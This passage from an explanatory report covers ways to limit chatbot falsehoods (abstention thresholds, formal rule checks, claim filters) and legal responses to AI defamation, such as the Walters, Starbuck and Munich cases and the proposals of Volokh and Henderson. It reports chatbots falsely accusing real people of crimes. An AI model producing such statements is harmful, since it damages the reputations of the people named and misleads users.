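TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, but that advantage came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3 8B. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. Its main benefit over TruthRL is therefore that an operator can adjust its coverage by moving a threshold, without retraining. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

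Accuracy training can weaken the model's signals of uncertainty, so the operator has to refit the probe on graded answers after this training. TAPS also sets how often the model answers but doesn't control how often those answers are wrong. In these tests, more than a fifth of the model's answers were incorrect.

### Checking answers against formal rules

In a narrow domain such as a company's refund policy, an operator can write the rules in formal logic and have a program test each answer against them. For example:

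refund allowed if and only if (days since purchase ≤ 30) and (package unopened).

A language model translates the customer's details and the chatbot's answer into the same terms. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks both the answer and its opposite.

| Can the answer be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answer follows from the rules |
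| No | Yes | The answer contradicts the rules |
| Yes | Yes | Information is missing |
| No | No | The rules or the stated details contradict each other |

Suppose a customer bought a kettle 20 days ago, and the chatbot promises a refund. If the customer hasn't said whether the package is open, the promise and its opposite are both consistent with the rules, so the chatbot should ask. If the package is unopened, the promise follows from the rules. If the customer had instead bought the kettle 40 days ago, the promise would contradict the rules.

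As with formal proofs, the translation is the weak point. The formal rule may leave out an exception for faulty goods, or the language model may turn "about a month ago" into 30 days. Someone also has to update the rules whenever the policy changes, and define vague terms such as "reasonable notice" before the solver can use them. The solver can't check statements about anything the rules don't cover, such as whether the kettle is quiet.

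### Choosing a restriction

The evidence that an operator has narrows the choice.

| Evidence available | Suitable restriction | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An authoritative text whose exact wording matters | Quotation only | A wrong passage or lost context |
| Rules precise enough for formal logic | Formal rule check | Mistranslated or outdated rules |
| Trusted documents that need summarizing | Answers from documents, with sufficiency and quotation checks | Overstated claims |
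| No documents, but a set of checked answers | Deleting claims or withholding answers below a threshold | Confident errors and unfamiliar questions |

How strict the restriction should be depends on how much harm an error could do, as does the right penalty in a test. A museum guide can use a lower threshold than a program that gives drug doses, which should quote the official leaflet or decline to answer. An operator without trusted documents or checked answers has no sound basis for choosing a threshold, and should send a qualified person any question where an error could injure someone.

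## Blocking a falsehood that has been reported

Even a carefully restricted chatbot produces some falsehoods, and sometimes the person a falsehood is about finds out and complains. The company then has to keep its chatbot from repeating that particular claim.

### From the complaint to the filter

Suppose that R.R., the man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having pleaded guilty to wire fraud, reports this to the company. The company's staff have four things to do:

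1. Confirm that the claim is false and that it is about the person who complained.
2. Decide what to block.
3. Test the block on reworded versions of the claim, and on true statements that should get through.
4. Keep checking whether the claim comes back.

The falsehood is fairly easy to confirm in this case. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh says a search of a news database and the web should show that the quotations don't exist, and court records would show no prosecution.

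An accusation that R.R. had bullied an employee would be much harder to check, since nobody keeps a complete record of such incidents. The verdict might be "not enough evidence", and the company would have to decide whether to block an accusation that it can't refute. If a credible source made the accusation and R.R. disputes it, Volokh is inclined to think that the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right.

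### Why a known falsehood is hard to match

Once someone has confirmed that a reported claim is false, blocking it resembles a copy check. The company adds the claim to a list, and a program compares every new answer with the list, without needing more evidence about whether the claim is true.

But a copy check matches wording, and the model can word the claim differently each time. The table shows how three simple filters would treat four invented answers. The first searches for the exact sentence "R.R. pleaded guilty to wire fraud", the second for R.R.'s name, and the third for his name together with "wire fraud".

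| Answer | Should the filter block it? | Exact sentence | Name | Name and "wire fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.R. pleaded guilty to wire fraud. | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| In 2018, R.R. admitted cheating investors online. | Yes | Misses | Blocks | Misses |
| There is no record that R.R. committed wire fraud. | No | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| R.R. gave a lecture on tax law. | No | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

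None of the three handles all four answers correctly. The third filter blocks the very sentence that would clear R.R.'s name.

A better filter would compare meanings. A second language model could check whether each answer about R.R. implies the listed claim, as the semantic entropy program does when it groups answers. The model would need the whole answer, because the name may appear in one sentence and "he admitted fraud" three sentences later. It would also have to distinguish between people who share a name. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, mention a technology expert, Jeffrey Battle, whom a chatbot confused with a convicted terrorist of the same name. A filter against "Jeffrey Battle is a convicted terrorist" would protect the expert but also block a true statement about the other man.

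The company can test only a sample of the questions people might ask. As Binns and Edwards explain, the operator of an ordinary database can try every possible query and see which ones return the wrong entry. But a chatbot accepts any text, a small change in a question can produce a very different answer, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. The sample should include plain questions about R.R., questions about accusations against him, questions that assume he is guilty, and questions in other languages.

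A clean result is weaker than it looks. If none of 200 test answers repeats the claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because

(1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05.

If people ask about R.R. 10,000 times a year, that rate would mean 150 false accusations. This estimate assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people ask, so the company should keep sampling real answers and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. A filter on the chatbot does not change the model, so another product built on the same model needs the filter too.

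### Blocked names and data-protection complaints

Companies have sometimes chosen the crudest filter. Binns and Edwards describe the case of Alexander Hanff, who discovered in 2023 that ChatGPT was generating false claims that he was dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and reported that the company had filtered his name instead. He then demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it does not seem to have done.

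In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had wrongly named as a guilty party in a bribery scandal. Hood had been a whistleblower in the case, so the filter also blocked correct answers that named him in that role. Another was "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake.

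In Europe, people can also complain under data-protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected or erased. The privacy organization noyb used this law in 2024 on behalf of a person whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about him. In 2025, noyb filed a second complaint about a Norwegian man who, ChatGPT had falsely said, had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The false story included correct details about his family and home town.

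A chatbot can get a birthday wrong in 364 or 365 ways, so a list of known falsehoods won't block errors well. The company would do better to store the right date and check answers against it, or to have the chatbot decline to give a date. For a private person who doesn't want the date published, declining is the only suitable choice.

Whether a filter satisfies the law depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data, because if the model contains the false information, a filter only hides it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model does not contain personal data, because it stores only fragments of words and their statistical relations. Binns and Edwards reply that some names, such as "Obama", are single tokens in OpenAI's models, and that a model represents a name differently depending on the words around it. They also point to research that located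 particular facts inside a model. Their argument is stronger for well-known people, and they accept that the commissioner may be right about people who hardly appear in the training data.

### Notice and blocking

In 2023, Volokh proposed a filter on claims. After the model had written an answer, a program would check it against a table of assertions known to be false and delete any it found. The company would write the program once and add an entry to the table after each justified complaint.

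The complaint matters because liability in American defamation law depends on what the defendant knew. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a standard called "actual malice". A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A company is unlikely to know that its chatbot will accuse R.R. of fraud, but it knows once he complains. Volokh argues that if it then lets the accusation continue, it acts knowingly or recklessly. He compares the company to a reporter who hears from R.R. that he never pleaded guilty but prints the story without checking. A bookstore can also be liable for a libelous book once someone has told it about the libel.

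Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless statements and miss some reworded accusations, but argues that the law should require only reasonable steps. In his view, most of the damage comes from people who look up R.R.'s name. Few would try to get around the filter, and those who did would probably realize the result was unreliable. He would also make the company prove that a workable filter is impossible. He doubts it could, given that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on a bar exam.

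The objection that filters catch too much is much stronger against name filters than against Volokh's proposal. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about R.R. in a year, and 200 of them repeat the accusation. A filter for the accusation that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers would let 10 accusations through and block 98 harmless answers. A filter on his name would stop all 200 accusations but also block all 9,800 harmless answers.

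But these rates are invented, and a bar exam score doesn't show how often a program confuses an accusation with its denial. A company that relies on such a filter should measure both error rates.

Henderson and colleagues raise two other difficulties. The model writes each answer anew, so there is often nothing to "take down" as there would be on a website, though a complaints procedure makes more sense when an error persists. People also abuse such procedures, and some have used unfounded complaints under the copyright rules for online content to remove material they disliked. Someone with a real conviction could likewise claim that the chatbot had invented it, so the company can't skip the first step and block whatever people report.

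### How liability could distort answers

The threat of lawsuits could also make chatbots less informative. Henderson and colleagues point out that a company can't know in advance what its model will generate about someone. To be safe, it might build a system that generates only positive statements about people, or no statements about them at all. Such a system would be a poor tool for teaching history, and it could conceal true information about a sexual predator.

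Basing liability on knowledge creates another bad incentive. A company that looks for errors and trains its model to avoid them produces evidence that it knew about them, so it might prefer not to look. Henderson and colleagues think that knowing about a general problem with false statements may not be enough to make a company liable, but that it may be liable if it knows its software regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing.

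They propose to drop the question of what the company knew or intended and to judge the design instead. A company would be liable for a false statement only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing the risk. Companies that did follow them would have a "safe harbor", meaning protection from liability. The practices could include:

- using more than a purely generative model in a search engine
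- correcting the model with human feedback
- responding to complaints about persistent errors
- restricting what the chatbot says on especially sensitive topics

The safe harbor would remove companies' incentive to avoid looking for falsehoods. But R.R. would get no compensation if the company had followed every required practice and the filter still failed. The rules would also need to keep chatbots from leaving out true but damaging facts, for example by requiring companies to test whether their chatbots still report well-documented convictions.

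### Two cases in Munich

Two cases before the Munich Regional Court show how the evidence differs between copied text and false text. In the November 2025 ruling on German song lyrics mentioned in the section on copying, the court largely sided with GEMA, a society that manages music rights, against OpenAI. GEMA had to show that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics whose rights it managed. The judges could compare the chatbot's output with the songs, without considering whether the lyrics were true.

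The 2026 case (26 O 869/26) concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* quotes The Decoder's report on the case. For some searches, the overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and when Google didn't respond appropriately, they obtained a temporary injunction.

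None of the pages the overview linked to connected the publishers with the dubious companies it mentioned, so the court concluded that the accusations were Google's own statements rather than search results from other people's websites. It held Google directly responsible for them.

The missing match helped to show whose statements they were. Whether they were false depended on facts about the publishers, and the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies.

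Google also argued that users could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is not generally free from liability just because people could disprove the statement by further research.

An older German case is closer to Volokh's proposal. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) describes a businessman who sued Google because its autocomplete added "fraud" and "Scientology" to his name. He lost in two courts, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice found that the suggestions infringed his rights. The court required Google to prevent similar violations once it knew of one, but not to filter all suggestions in advance. Wachter and colleagues compare this obligation to a duty to retrain a chatbot to correct known errors.

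### Disclaimers and care in American courts

In the United States, the most developed decision so far went in favor of the AI company. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organization. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before a trial but after both sides had gathered evidence. A legal commentary published by Mondaq gives the main reasons:

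- OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact.
- OpenAI had not been negligent. Its expert testified that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.
- The journalist never passed the accusation on, and Walters testified that it had done him no actual damage.

The commentary concludes that a single error makes a weak case. A plaintiff has a better chance if the chatbot repeated the falsehood after the company received a complaint and failed to correct it. Anyone in R.R.'s position should therefore save the questions and answers, with their dates, and a copy of the complaint. The company should record when it received the complaint, what it checked and how it tested the filter.

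In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed a similar suit against Google to proceed. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, child rape and other crimes. Google does not claim the statements are true. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), Google argued that its warnings kept any reasonable person from relying on the answers. Judge Meghan Adams declined to rule on that argument yet, because the court didn't know which users had seen which warning. She said the Walters case was different because the Georgia court had ruled on a full record. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that anyone believed the accusation.

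At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, a lower bar than in federal courts, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed Starbuck. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a number that came from the AI itself. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accuses of constant falsehoods. The judge accepted the number as possible for now, but it is unverified, and Google's own records would be much better evidence.

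Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. He says he learned this from the chatbot too, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) treats the allegation as a theory for proving actual malice. A documented complaint that Google ignored would be more convincing evidence of what the company knew than a chatbot's account of its own design.

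The Georgia court accepted a disclaimer as a defense, the Munich court rejected a similar argument, and the Delaware court postponed the question. Henderson and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that disclaimers would rarely protect a company. They noted that many users dismiss disclaimers as boilerplate, and that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT in an app store as giving "Instant Answers". Readers also can't tell from a blanket warning which answers are wrong.

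### A general duty of truth

All of these remedies need a victim who notices the falsehood and complains. Wachter and colleagues are more concerned about errors that nobody reports. They call these "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. An answer that misstates the cause of a war defames no one, but many such answers could damage education and science over time.

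They examined European law and found few duties to tell the truth, most of them limited to particular professions or public institutions. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but this requirement does not cover whether the chatbot's answers are correct. They therefore propose a legal duty for developers to minimize careless speech. Developers would have to make their models more truthful, draw on varied and representative sources, and publicly report how they do this. The public would help decide disputed topics so that neither a company nor a government would be the sole judge of truth.

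One objection is that developers would become too cautious. Volokh makes this argument about defamation suits in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy), but it also applies to a broader duty. Juries may blame a company even for the best possible design, and a defense is expensive even when it succeeds. Companies may therefore limit what their chatbots say about real people, including accurate information. OpenAI can pay for lawyers and insurance, but a small competitor may not be able to. Volokh calls the question hard and does not consider this objection decisive, since makers of other products bear similar costs.

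How far the objection applies to the Oxford proposal depends on how the proposal is enforced. If the duty concerns methods, such as the choice of sources and public reporting, a developer can comply without suppressing every doubtful statement. A fine for each false statement would create the pressure that Volokh describes. A limit on the error rate would fall in between, but a regulator would first have to specify the test used to measure it. Of OpenAI's two published figures for the share of incorrect claims by GPT-5 (thinking), 4.5% and 1.1%, only the second would meet a 2% limit.
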